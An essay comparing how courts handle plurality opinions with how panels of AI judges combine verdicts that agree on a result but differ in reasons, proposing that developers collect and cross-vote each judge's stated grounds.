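# Combining AI judges that agree on a verdict but give different reasons: what the law of plurality opinions offers

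## How courts and panels of AI judges reach a result

A panel of AI judges is a group of AI models that each assess the same output separately. A program then combines their assessments, usually by a vote. Developers use such panels to grade outputs that no simple check can grade, for instance to decide whether a chatbot's answer is safe. Suppose a user asks why bleach and ammonia must never be mixed, and the chatbot explains that the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Three AI judges all accept this answer, each for a different reason. The first accepts it because the information is already public on the bottle's label. The second accepts it because it works as a warning. The third accepts it because it has no quantities or steps that would help anyone make the gas on purpose.

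The program records three votes to none for accepting the answer, which is fine for that answer alone. The problem arises when another user asks how much of each product would fill a room with gas, and the chatbot assembles the figures from published toxicology papers. "Acceptable because the information is public" applies to this answer too, but the other two reasons do not. Someone who took the first verdict to mean that the panel allows public information would expect it to accept again, but the panel would probably reject this answer by two votes to one. Only one judge supported each reason, so it is unclear what the panel decided beyond accepting the first answer.

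Judges on appellate courts, which review the decisions of lower courts, often agree on who should win but disagree on why. Later courts have long had to work out what rule such a case establishes. The US Supreme Court has a doctrine for this, and how much of it AI panels can borrow depends first on how courts and AI panels each reach a result.

### How an appellate court decides

The nine justices of the Supreme Court read briefs, hear the lawyers, and then meet alone. According to the U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*, the Chief Justice speaks first and the others follow in order of seniority, without interruption. They then vote on the outcome in the same order. The Chief Justice picks a justice on the winning side to write an opinion that gives the reasons. If the Chief Justice is on the losing side, the most senior justice in the majority picks. The draft becomes the opinion of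 the Court only if a majority agrees to all of its contents, which justices do by "signing onto" it. Because the Court counts support for the result and for the reasons separately, a majority can agree on the result without agreeing on the reasons.

A *majority opinion* is one that more than half of the court has signed, which means at least five justices when all nine sit. *Supreme Court 101* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court's guide for students, explains that it binds all lower courts. The *holding* is the rule that the decided case stands for and that later courts must follow. A justice on the losing side may write a *dissent*. A justice who votes with the winning side but rejects its reasoning writes a *concurrence in the judgment*, while one who signs the main opinion but has something to add writes a *concurrence*. If the winning side splits and no opinion gets a majority of the court,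 the opinion with the most support on that side is the *plurality opinion*.

In *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966), six justices voted against letting a state ban an eighteenth-century erotic novel as obscene, but no more than three agreed on a reason. Three signed an opinion that protected any work unless, among other conditions, it was "utterly without redeeming social value". Two others thought the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech forbids the government to suppress obscenity at all. The sixth would have let the government suppress only hard-core pornography.

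The Congressional Research Service's briefing *What Happens When Five Supreme Court Justices Can’t Agree?* (2018) discusses which opinion, if any, becomes the law when a majority of justices agree on the result but not on the reasons. It notes that these decisions had become more common over the preceding decades, often in the most contested areas, such as abortion and capital punishment.

The Court gave its answer in *Marks v. United States* (1977). The defendants were charged with shipping obscene material over a period that ended in February 1973, a few months before the Court replaced the *Memoirs* test with one that made convictions easier. They wanted the *Memoirs* test applied to their case. The appeals court refused, reasoning that no more than three justices had ever supported that test and so it had never become law. The Supreme Court disagreed. When the Court is divided and no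 single rationale for the result has the support of five justices, Justice Powell wrote in the opinion, the holding "may be viewed as that position taken by those Members who concurred ..." (FindLaw). Under this rule, the three-justice opinion in *Memoirs* had been the law.

This is the narrowest-grounds rule, or *Marks* rule. A *ground* here is a reason stated as a rule that would also decide other cases, such as "acceptable because the information is public". Lower courts have disagreed ever since about which of several grounds is the narrowest and what to do when none is. The Supreme Court has conceded that the test is "more easily stated than applied".

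### What an AI judge receives and returns

An AI judge is usually an ordinary large language model, like those behind chatbots, instructed to assess text instead of writing it. Some judges are smaller models trained only to label text as safe or unsafe. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) distinguish three set-ups in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. The judge may rate a single output using its own judgment, rate it against a reference answer, or pick the better of two outputs.

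How much a judge sees affects how many different reasons it could have for its verdict. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), built at Microsoft, tests how well AI systems read Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Experts broke each reference answer into small claims and checked them in advance. The judge receives the question, one such claim and the system's answer, but not the file, and only has to decide whether the answer states the claim. Two judges who both say yes have little room to differ in their reasons, whereas two judges who agree on "Is this response safe?" have a great deal.

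AI judges also differ in what they return. The simplest output is a *verdict*, the judge's bottom-line answer. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a set of legal tasks at the level of a magistrate, each judge reads the question, the official grading scheme and the response, then returns a score from 0 to 10 with a brief justification. The judges are not told which model wrote the response. Other designs split the assessment into *criteria*, separate questions that the judge answers one by one. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), the judge answers six yes-or-no questions, including whether the response is a refusal, whether it is safe and whether it carries a warning, and explains each answer in one line.

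*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) takes this furthest. Its open-source software puts each criterion to each judge in a separate call, so three judges and six criteria make eighteen calls. For a yes-or-no criterion, the judge replies that the output meets it, that the output fails it, or that it cannot tell, and must always give a reason. When there are several judges, the software keeps each one's reasons. Although people less often look up why judges agreed, a reviewer can do that as easily as looking up why they disagreed.

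Some panels give no reasons. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems that look up documents before they answer, uses three safety models from Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and labels a response unsafe when at least two of them flag it. The three models use different lists of harms. Google's covers dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, while the Allen Institute's covers privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. One model could flag a response for hate speech and another for a breach of privacy, and the label would be the same as if both had flagged it for the same reason. This is like the bleach example, but with a rejection instead of an acceptance, and here nobody could tell from the labels alone that the reasons differed.

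### From one large judge to a panel

Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere proposed the "panel of LLM evaluators" because a single large judge was expensive and tended to favour outputs from its own model family. Their panel had three small models from three companies, and each model scored outputs independently. They took the most common vote when outputs were scored as correct or incorrect, but averaged scores on a five-point scale because three judges often produced no clear majority there.

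They then used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely the panel agreed with human graders. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. On one set of factual questions, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4, the usual judge at the time, scored 0.627. On another set, one of the panel's three small models scored slightly higher alone (0.873) than the panel did (0.867). But the panel did consistently well, and it cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4. The models are long out of date, but Shaik and colleagues cite the design as the basis for their own panel, in which GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 decide each claim by two votes out of three.

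Panels of AI judges are used in training as well as in benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and a reward steers it toward the better ones. Where no automatic check exists, a judge's score can serve as the reward. Developers mostly use a single judge for this, but Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried pairs. They trained a small model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. With one judge, the trained model scored between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Averaging the ratings of two judges gave 0.307, which was between the scores achieved with each judge alone. The score rose to 0.347 when they removed from the training signal the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most.

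Researchers also use panels of AI judges in safety testing, and a developer deciding whether a model is fit for release would rely on the kind of labels they produce. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presents a patch meant to make altered models safe again, and all of its headline results are decided by majority vote of three judges. The three agreed unanimously on only about 22% of about 280,000 responses, so most of the labels behind those results came from a split panel, which the headline figures don't show.

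### Majority vote and the meaning of unanimity

Majority vote is the default for verdicts, and averaging is usual for scores, as in *Magis-Bench*. Rao and Callison-Burch's software also offers a weighted vote, a unanimity rule, and a rule under which a single vote is enough.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim observe in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) that people often treat consensus among AI judges as strong evidence that a verdict is correct. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) gives extra weight to broad agreement in a panel of seven safety judges. It labels a response harmful if more than half of the judges that respond call it harmful. Its subset of responses on which the judges substantively agree has a stricter rule, and includes only those that no judge called harmful or that at least five of the seven did. A response that four of the seven call harmful is therefore labeled harmful but left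 out of the subset. The stricter rule is understandable, because overall agreement among the seven was about 0.23 on a version of kappa for larger groups.

Unanimous verdicts from AI judges deserve some trust, but less than users tend to give them. Hossain and colleagues point out that AI judges often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the unanimous verdicts of nine judges were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from independent judges would almost never have been wrong.

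The bleach answer raises a different problem from shared error, which already has a growing literature. The filters of Liu and colleagues and of *Do Encoders Suffice?* compare verdicts or ratings, but not reasons. Such a filter would not distinguish three judges who accept an answer on three incompatible grounds from three who fully agree. A court would report such a split in reasoning as a plurality decision, which lawyers would treat with suspicion.

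### Negotiation and repeat questions

Panels of AI judges differ from courts in two ways that affect nearly everything they could borrow from a court's rules. The first is that justices negotiate. In the Supreme Court Historical Society's *How The Court Works*, Justice Brennan recalls circulating ten printed drafts before one became the opinion of the Court, and says that dissents often change votes, sometimes enough to turn the dissent into the majority. According to the U.S. Courts' account, an author who ignores colleagues' comments may lose the majority. So when a plurality opinion appears, the justices have usually had the chance to find a common reason and have failed.

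AI judges normally don't try to agree on a joint opinion. Each answers in a separate call and never sees what the others wrote. Different reasons may mean that the judges would decide other cases differently, or only that each mentioned a different one of several considerations they all accept. The lack of a majority reason is therefore weaker evidence of real disagreement in an AI panel than in a court. Some AI judges do confer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes one such system, ChatEval, in which judges take on different personas and debate an output over several turns. They still finish with a vote or an average, and don't have to agree on a joint opinion.

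The other difference favours the AI panel, whose judges can be given new cases as often as anyone likes, for the price of a model call each time. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) had two small models each evaluate 1,000 answers thirty times, with written feedback and a rating each time. A lower court that wants to know how the justices would apply their reasons to new facts has only the published opinions to go on, unless the Supreme Court takes another case on the point. The Court accepts about 70 to 80 of the 5,000 to 7,000 petitions it receives each year.

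Someone auditing the panel in the bleach example could therefore give all three judges the toxicology answer and see which ones still accept it. They could also change the original answer one feature at a time, such as by removing the warning or adding quantities, and see which verdicts change. Some verdicts may vary between runs even when the answer stays the same. When Shaik and colleagues had their panel grade the same answers three times, the overall scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.2 percentage points, though individual verdicts can flip while the average stays steady. The judges also have to be the same model versions as before, or the results will describe a different panel. Within those limits, an auditor can test directly much of what a lower court has to infer from old opinions.

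## Deciding what the judges have to agree on

Later courts use the narrowest-grounds rule to work out what a decision stands for once a majority has decided the result. Six justices decided *Memoirs* by voting against the ban on the novel, eleven years before *Marks*, and the rule played no part in that result.

An AI panel that only has to pass or block one output therefore needs no such rule. A vote of three to none is enough to show the user the bleach answer, even though the judges had three different reasons. The reasons start to matter when someone reuses them or the verdict. A developer might copy a reason into the rubric (the written grading scheme), send it to the chatbot as feedback, or show the verdict to judges as an example for later cases. Each of these uses assumes that the verdict establishes something beyond the acceptability of that one answer, but the vote did not settle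 what that is.

Most groups that vote don't have to agree on their reasons. *Ruling Majorities and Reasoning Pluralities* (Levmore, 2002) points out that legislators can pass a bill, and voters can elect a politician, for unrelated or even inconsistent reasons, because nobody has to follow those reasons later. Courts are different because they use precedent to delegate to lower courts, which act on the higher courts' reasons. Someone who runs a panel of AI judges can start by asking who, if anyone, will act on their reasons.

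Sometimes what a verdict requires depends on the reasons for it. An appellate court can *remand* a case, or send it back to the lower court for more work. If a majority votes to remand for different reasons, the lower court has to piece together its instructions from several opinions. Levmore finds it "a bit fanciful" to say that such a majority agreed on a result at all.

AI panels have the same difficulty whenever "revise" is one of the possible verdicts. Suppose a chatbot drafts advice on taking ibuprofen and two of three judges vote to send it back. One would add a warning about kidney disease. The other would cut some warnings, on the grounds that the draft already has so many that nobody will read them. A majority supports revision, but only one judge supports each change. The chatbot can't tell from the vote which change to make, and attempting both might satisfy neither judge.

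### Why courts accept split reasons but not split results

On a three-judge federal appeals panel, two judges must agree on whether to affirm, reverse or remand, but they need not agree on why. American courts once gave split opinions no weight as precedent and used such cases only for their results. An AI developer can likewise keep a verdict without taking any rule from it.

Levmore explains the different treatment using voting theory. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. It may be the first choice of very few people, so a group that counts only first choices can miss it. Levmore imagines five judges setting a prison sentence. Two want 25 years, the most popular choice, and the other three want 10, 8 and 0. But if each judge prefers whichever sentence is closer to their own, 10 years beats 25 by three votes to two, beats 8 by three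 to two, and beats 0 by four to one.

Sometimes there is no such option. Suppose the judge who wants 0 years objects to a flaw in the procedure, but thinks any punishment should match the 25 years that others received for similar crimes. This judge now prefers 25 years to 10. So 25 beats 10 by three to two, 10 still beats 0, and 0 beats 25 by three to two. This is a *cycle*, so whatever the group chooses, a majority would have preferred something else, and the choice may depend on something as arbitrary as the order of voting.

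Levmore argues that courts insist on a majority where a Condorcet winner probably exists and a later reader might miss it. A panel usually has only three possible results, so a Condorcet winner is likely. The number of possible reasons has no such limit, because any judge can propose a compromise or a new argument, and each addition could create a cycle. If the reasons do cycle, forcing the judges to agree on one would make the choice arbitrary, and it may be better to leave it to a later court. If they don't cycle, the judges can usually find the shared reason themselves, because they bargain over the opinion.

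Levmore says the claim that reasons cycle more often than results is a conjecture, and the article has no count of real cases to support it. Levmore also concedes that much of the argument would fail if appellate courts had as many possible results as reasons, which the federal statute arguably allows. When a three-judge court splits two to one, the judges on the winning side can disagree about reasons, but their disagreement can't form a cycle because there are only two of them.

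Half of this account fits AI panels better than it fits courts. When a panel can only accept or reject, an odd number of judges always produces a majority if none abstains, and majority preferences cannot form a cycle. But when the judges write their reasons freely, the number of possible reasons is unlimited.

The other half does not fit AI judges. Levmore can trust a court to find a shared reason because its judges bargain, which AI judges normally don't do. There might be a reason for accepting the bleach answer that all three judges would rank above their own but that none of them wrote down. A developer can look for one by having the judges vote on every pair of candidate reasons. Levmore dismisses this method for a large electorate because six options would need fifteen polls, but for three AI judges, fifteen polls are only 45 model calls. If no reason wins all its contests, the developer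 at least knows that there was no majority reason to find.

### Agreement without a shared theory

It isn't obvious that people who agree on a result should try to agree on the reasons. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, defends leaving the deeper reasons unsettled. On this account, people in legal disputes agree on an outcome and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, two judges could agree that the police needed a warrant to search a particular phone while disagreeing about what privacy is for. Sunstein thinks agreeing in this way makes society more stable and lets people with different convictions show each other respect.

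Neither benefit matters much for three models that never interact, but the advice to become more particular is still useful. The three bleach judges might all accept the statement "this answer names the gas and the danger and goes no further", even if they disagree about whether public information is always acceptable. Until someone finds such a statement, Sunstein's defence doesn't apply to them, because it concerns people who share at least a low-level explanation and the judges have so far shared only a verdict.

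The usual objection to this kind of agreement is that it gives no guidance for the next case. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down an Iowa law that banned certain trucks from the state, but had no majority opinion. In a dissent that Levmore quotes, Justice Rehnquist complained that the decision gave "no guidance whatsoever" to other states about whether their own laws were valid. Trucking companies also knew only that Iowa's law was invalid.

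This is roughly the conventional view that a decision with no controlling opinion binds the parties and has no other legal effect. Capps disagrees in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* (2026), arguing that later courts must at least treat the judgment as correct and ask what else they would believe if it were correct.

Capps shows how this works with a judge who must decide whether people can sue federal agents directly under the Third Amendment, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private homes. The Supreme Court is about to decide the same question for the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Beforehand, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that both amendments allow such suits, 5% that only the Fourth does, 5% that only the Third does, and 80% that neither does. The Court then rules that the Fourth Amendment does, which eliminates the last two possibilities.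 The judge scales the remaining 10% and 5% up to total 100%, keeping their ratio of two to one. The judge now thinks there is a 67% chance that the Third Amendment allows suits, up from 15%, although the Court never mentioned it.

In this example the Court did announce a rule, but Capps would have judges reason the same way from a result alone. If Capps is right, Rehnquist's objection is too strong. A verdict without an agreed reason is still informative, but what readers infer from it depends on what they already believed. If readers know only that the panel accepted the bleach answer, those who thought public availability usually decides such cases will expect it to accept the toxicology answer too, while those who thought quantities decide them will expect it to reject that answer.

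A model trained on the panel's verdicts is in a similar position to these readers. From the bleach verdict alone, it could learn to give public information, to give warnings or to leave out quantities. Thousands of verdicts may reduce the problem if many of them cover answers like the toxicology one, which the panel would probably reject. The model can then learn how the panel votes without seeing its reasons. If the training set has hardly any such answers, the verdicts fit all three lessons about equally well. A sentence in the rubric is riskier than a single training label, because it applies to every later case and no other verdict corrects it.

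### When a verdict needs agreement on reasons

So far the judges' reasons have mattered only after the verdict. But criminal juries sometimes have to agree on more than guilt for their verdict to count, and two Supreme Court cases show what jurors must agree on and what they can disagree about.

*Schad v. Arizona* (1991, reproduced on FindLaw) concerned Edward Schad, whom police found driving the car of a 74-year-old man who had been strangled. Arizona's definition of first-degree murder included both premeditated killing and killing in the course of a robbery, and the prosecutor argued both. The trial judge told the jurors that all twelve had to agree on whether Schad was guilty, but did not require them to agree on which kind of murder he had committed. They convicted him, and he was sentenced to death. Six jurors could have believed that he planned the killing and the other six that he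 killed the man during a robbery.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, but no majority agreed on the reasons, so *Schad* is itself a plurality decision. Justice Souter, writing for four justices, treated the two theories as different ways of committing a single crime. He relied on long practice and on the view that people could reasonably regard the two states of mind as equally blameworthy. But he said a state could not create an offence called "Crime" and convict someone because some jurors found embezzlement and others reckless driving.

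Justice Scalia, who supplied the fifth vote, relied only on history, but he also gave the best argument for letting jurors differ. In his example, a woman's body is found after a house fire, and the evidence clearly shows that the defendant meant to murder her. Six jurors think he strangled her and started the fire by accident as he fled. The other six think he left her unconscious and set the fire to kill her. Scalia thought it would be absurd to free him because the jurors disagreed about how he killed her. But he did not think equal blame was enough to justify combining two theories, since nobody would allow a charge that a defendant had assaulted either X on Tuesday or Y on Wednesday, even though the two assaults are equally bad.

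Justice White's dissent is the most useful opinion for anyone auditing verdicts. White pointed out that the jurors' theory of the murder mattered at sentencing, because a death sentence for a killing during a robbery required a further finding, for instance that the defendant had killed or meant to kill. He also noted that Schad had been convicted once before. The instructions at that first trial were faulty for one kind of murder but not the other, and a court overturned the conviction because nobody could tell which kind the jurors had relied on. Likewise, if a developer discovers that one of the criteria given to a panel of AI judges was badly worded, a bare "accept" does not show whether the verdict depended on it.

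*Richardson v. United States* (1999), also on FindLaw, reached the opposite result. Prosecutors charged Eddie Richardson, the head of a Chicago gang, with running a "continuing criminal enterprise". The charge required a "continuing series of violations" of the drug laws and carried at least twenty years in prison. The trial judge told the jurors that they had to agree on at least three violations, but not on which three. Suppose the prosecutors had alleged twelve sales. Four groups of three jurors could each have believed in a separate set of three sales, and all twelve jurors would have voted to convict even though no sale had convinced more than three of them.

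Six justices held that the jury had to agree on the specific violations. Justice Breyer's opinion relied on the wording of the statute, since a "violation" is normally something a jury must find, on the lack of any tradition of treating it otherwise, and on the risk of unfairness. The drug laws had about ninety sections, covering everything from removing labels to endangering life, so a general vote could hide wide disagreement about what the defendant had done. Jurors might also skip the details and infer guilt from general suspicion. This time lawyers had a majority opinion to work from, and within two months Finkelstein (1999), in *Potential Impact of Richardson v. United States on Criminal Tax Cases*, was advising government lawyers about its use in tax prosecutions.

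Jurors must agree on what lawyers call the *elements* of a crime, but not on the *means* by which the defendant carried them out. To convict someone of burglary, they must agree that he broke in, but not on whether he used a screwdriver or a crowbar. Souter thought that no single test could separate elements from means, and rejected one based on whether the alternatives belonged to "distinct conceptual groupings". An appeals court had used that test to divide six ways of dealing with a stolen vehicle into "housing" and "marketing", but one could just as well call all six "trafficking". Anyone who sorts AI judges' reasons into "same" and "different" will run into this problem.

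Still, two differences between the cases give a workable test for AI panels. The theories in *Schad* concerned a single killing and carried the same maximum penalty, while the violations in *Richardson* were separate events of very different seriousness. So judges can be allowed different reasons if those reasons concern the same event and would lead to the same consequence. This test simplifies the law, because *Schad* also relied heavily on history, but AI panels have no comparable history to consult.

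Suppose two of three judges flag the same sentence about dosage in a chatbot's medical answer. One thinks the patient would take too much at once, and the other thinks the patient would take it too often. If the only decision is whether to block the answer, this difference doesn't matter, just as jurors don't have to agree on whether a burglar used a screwdriver or a crowbar. Now suppose one judge flags hate speech in the first paragraph and another flags a home address in the fourth. These are separate faults, like an assault on X on Tuesday and an assault on Y on Wednesday. A developer may still want to block the response, because either fault could justify it. But if the program records a privacy violation or suspends the user who requested the address, it is acting on a fault that only one judge found.

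Developers can settle many of these cases in advance. Souter thought that legislatures should normally decide which facts are elements, and a developer who writes the rubric is in the legislature's position. If it matters whether an answer breaches someone's privacy, the developer can make that a separate criterion and require a majority on it. But voting on criteria separately can lead to the doctrinal paradox, in which the majority votes on the criteria imply one result while most of the judges' overall verdicts are for the other.

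The developer also has to decide which verdict should require the judges to agree on a reason. Jurors must agree on one to convict, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake, but they can acquit even if each has a different doubt. For a panel that checks whether a new model is safe to release, the worse mistake is usually to approve a dangerous one, so approval should require an agreed reason. This will make approval harder to get. The government raised a similar difficulty in *Richardson*, and Breyer replied that if prosecutors had trouble proving specific sales, perhaps there was no series. If a panel can't agree on any one reason why a model is safe, that is grounds for more testing before release.

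### What each use of a verdict requires

| Use of the panel's result | What the judges must agree on | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Show or block one output | The verdict | The verdict is wrong, but the split in reasons does no further harm |
| Report how often a model's outputs are unsafe | The verdict, using the same list of faults | Two models get the same score for very different faults |
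| Send an output back for revision | The fault to fix | The chatbot fixes one judge's complaint and makes another's worse |
| Train a model on the verdicts | The verdict, across enough examples to separate the possible reasons | The model learns that anything public is acceptable |
| Record a specific violation or penalise a user | The specific violation | Two judges voted "unsafe", but only one found the violation on record |
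| Approve a model for release | The verdict and at least one reason for it | One reason turns out to be mistaken, and nobody knows whether the approval still holds |
| Add a rule to the rubric | The ground, in the words of the rule | The new rule admits outputs that most of the panel would reject |
| Use the verdict as precedent | The ground, or a plurality rule for choosing one | Later judges accept the toxicology answer because the panel accepted the bleach answer |

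## Collecting reasons that can be compared

Most AI judges give their reasons in a line or two of free text, which is hard to count. The three reasons for accepting the bleach answer seem to have one vote each, but nobody asked the judges whether they would also have accepted it for the others' reasons.

The Supreme Court's longer opinions come in numbered parts, and a justice can join some parts without joining the others. This shows which parts of the reasoning each justice accepts.

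### How an opinion in parts revealed a majority reason

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorise a president to impose tariffs. The Act allows a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Trump had relied on those two words to tax imports from all US trading partners, at rates that at one point reached 145% on most Chinese goods.

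The six disagreed about how to reach that result. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts look for clear authorisation from Congress, not vague wording, before reading a law as granting the executive extraordinary power. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the Act was enough. Kagan, who had dissented from earlier decisions that used the doctrine, pointed out that the Act combines nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", with eleven kinds of transaction. That makes 99 powers, and none of the 98 besides the one in dispute involves raising revenue.

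Roberts wrote a single opinion and divided it so that his colleagues could join the parts they agreed with.

| Part | What it covers | Justices in support |
|---|---|---|
| I | The facts and the history of the case | Six |
| II-A-1 | The Constitution gives the power to tax, which includes tariffs, to Congress | Six |
| II-A-2 | Under the major questions doctrine, the president needs clear authorisation and has none | Three |
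| II-B | In this Act, the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs | Six |
| III | The conclusion, which repeats the demand for clear authorisation | Three |

Part II-B therefore gives lower courts a reason that a majority endorsed. If Roberts had not divided his opinion into parts, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson could not have joined it without endorsing a doctrine they thought unnecessary. There would probably have been two opinions with three signatures each, and later courts would have had to work out whether both made the same argument in different words.

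Part III shows how little it takes to lose votes. Three of the six justices did not join it, although all six agreed with its formal statement that the Act does not authorise tariffs. They presumably declined because the same few paragraphs repeat the demand for clear authorisation. The conclusion is part of the majority opinion only because Roberts had also written it into Part II-B.

Counting signatures can also understate the support for a reason. Jackson wrote a separate opinion that relied on the congressional reports behind the Act, and nobody else joined it. But Kagan's opinion, which Sotomayor and Jackson joined, cites congressional reports in a footnote as further proof of the same point. So at least three justices accepted this kind of evidence.

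Justices who sign the same words also sometimes understand them differently. Gorsuch wrote that Kagan and the two who agreed with her had joined a part that applies the major questions doctrine, meaning Part II-B. Kagan replied in a footnote that he had not converted her. Even the three justices who voted for Part II-A-2 disagree about the doctrine. Barrett regards it as a way of finding the most natural reading of a statute, and understands Gorsuch to demand that Congress speak precisely whenever it gives away a major power. We can count signatures to see how many justices accept a wording, but we will learn whether they apply it the same way only from new cases.

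### Four questions for each judge

An AI panel can copy this arrangement without the negotiation. The developer asks each judge for its answer on every criterion, the ground for its verdict, and any trade-off it made between criteria. The developer then asks every judge whether it accepts each ground, yes or no. Each judge has to provide the first three items before it sees what the others wrote, or the panel loses the independence that makes several judges useful.

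Criterion answers are the easiest to compare, because every judge has answered the same question. Rao and Callison-Burch's software collects them in a separate call for each criterion and requires a reason each time, but Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found that this combination works badly. They had twelve models compare pairs of chatbot answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and checked the results against human preferences. When the judges had to give reasons, separate calls lowered all twelve judges' agreement with people, by an average of 3.0 points compared with a single call for all five criteria. (Agreement was measured by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to each possible label.) Without reasons, the average difference was only 0.2 points.

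The drawback of asking everything in one call is that the answers may not be independent. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four AI judges score answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style in one pass. The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. A correct answer can be long-winded, so scores for correctness and conciseness should not track each other that closely. The judges may have based all five scores on one overall impression. When they scored one criterion at a time, the raw scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the models being judged stayed the same.

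A reasonable compromise is to collect all the criterion answers in one call, with short reasons, and then repeat a sample in separate calls without reasons. If a judge's answers on a criterion change a lot between the combined and separate calls, the developer should not treat those answers as separate findings.

Next, the judge states its ground, for instance by completing the sentence "Accept any answer that ...". A remark such as "the label already tells people this" is too narrow, because it covers only one answer. The judge should also say whether the ground is enough by itself. If it would accept the bleach answer only because there is a warning and there are no quantities, it has one ground with two conditions, and recording them as two grounds would misstate its position. It should leave out any claim the verdict doesn't need, since an extra claim can lose votes, as it did in Part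 III.

#### Declaring the trade-off

Even when judges answer every criterion in a rubric, the verdict may remain open. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. One response names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends only one way and uses no more than twelve words. The rubric has a criterion for each of these four features, so each response meets two. If the two criteria that the first response meets are weighted 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, the first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin.

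The general test is short. For each criterion $k$, let $x_k$ be 1 if response A does better, −1 if B does better and 0 if they are level, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that criterion. A's lead over B is then

$$\sum_k w_k x_k.$$

The rubric supports a verdict for A only if this lead is positive under every set of weights that the rubric allows. In the campus example, the lead ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric does not determine a winner. A judge that names one anyway must have added a premise about which criteria matter more. If the judge does not state that premise, Pan and colleagues call this *silent value completion*. The term means only that the premise is missing from the record, and they make no claim about what happens inside the model.

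To see how often judges do this, the researchers gave six open-weight models the exact criterion results for 4,200 pairs of responses, so the models had no text to misread. The prompt told them to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and to report the result as undetermined if each response was better on something. It banned deciding by the majority of criteria. Without a reasoning step, all six models were perfect on the 2,855 pairs that involved no conflict. On the other 1,345, the best model wrongly named a winner in 9% of cases and the worst in 81%. The researchers then swapped the order of the responses to exclude choices that depended on position. In all 577 cases where a model picked the same response both times, it had followed the banned majority rule.

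Models that reason before they answer broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning cannot recover a trade-off that the developer never specified. Pan and colleagues showed GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger judge, 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. With the rule in its prompt, it never named a winner. When the rubric left the trade-off open, it named one in 176 of the 400 presentations, and in 119 of those it did not state the premise it had used. The two prompts also asked for different answer formats, so the missing rule may not account for the whole difference.

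So the judge's form needs a field for stating which criterion prevailed over which, and it must allow "undetermined" as a verdict. Pan and colleagues recommend that ordinary code, rather than the judge, then combine the criterion scores and log any added premise. This makes a missing premise easy to spot, because the code cannot reach the judge's verdict without it.

Verdicts that depend on a declared trade-off should also carry a separate mark. In a set of 30,425 comparisons that people had scored on four criteria, the strict rule (better on at least one criterion and worse on none) decided 78.0%. It contradicted the person's overall preference in 0.9% of the decided cases where the person had one. Pan and colleagues then declared a reasonable trade-off, in which each criterion should count for between 20% and 40% of the total. That decided a further 2.5% of comparisons, but the disagreement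 rate among these was 3.9%.

The program should also keep each judge's scores separate. On another set of human ratings, the strict rule contradicted a person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's own criterion scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average scores of three other people. An average of the panel's scores is a poor guide to why any one judge voted as it did, though it may be useful for other purposes.

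#### Putting every ground to every judge

The last step corresponds to the justices' choice of which parts to join. The program gathers the grounds, merges duplicates, removes any sign of who wrote them and puts them to the panel. For each ground, each judge answers "Would this be enough, by itself, to accept this output?" with yes, no or cannot tell. Three judges with one ground each produce nine answers, six of them new, but the step takes only three extra calls because each judge can answer about all the grounds in one call. This step is a proposal, and a developer should try it on familiar cases before relying on it.

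Suppose the bleach judges answer as follows.

| Ground | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any answer whose information is public | Yes (its own ground) | No | No |
| Accept any answer that works as a warning | Yes | Yes (its own ground) | No |
| Accept any answer without quantities or steps for causing harm | Yes | Yes | Yes (its own ground) |

The free-text reasons suggested a three-way split. These answers show one ground that all three judges accept, much as Part II-B did for the six justices, and another that only its author supports. They also explain the two likely votes against the toxicology answer, since only the first judge thinks public information is enough. How often agreeing judges really differ has to be measured, and estimating how much evidence their agreement provides also requires a full set of answers.

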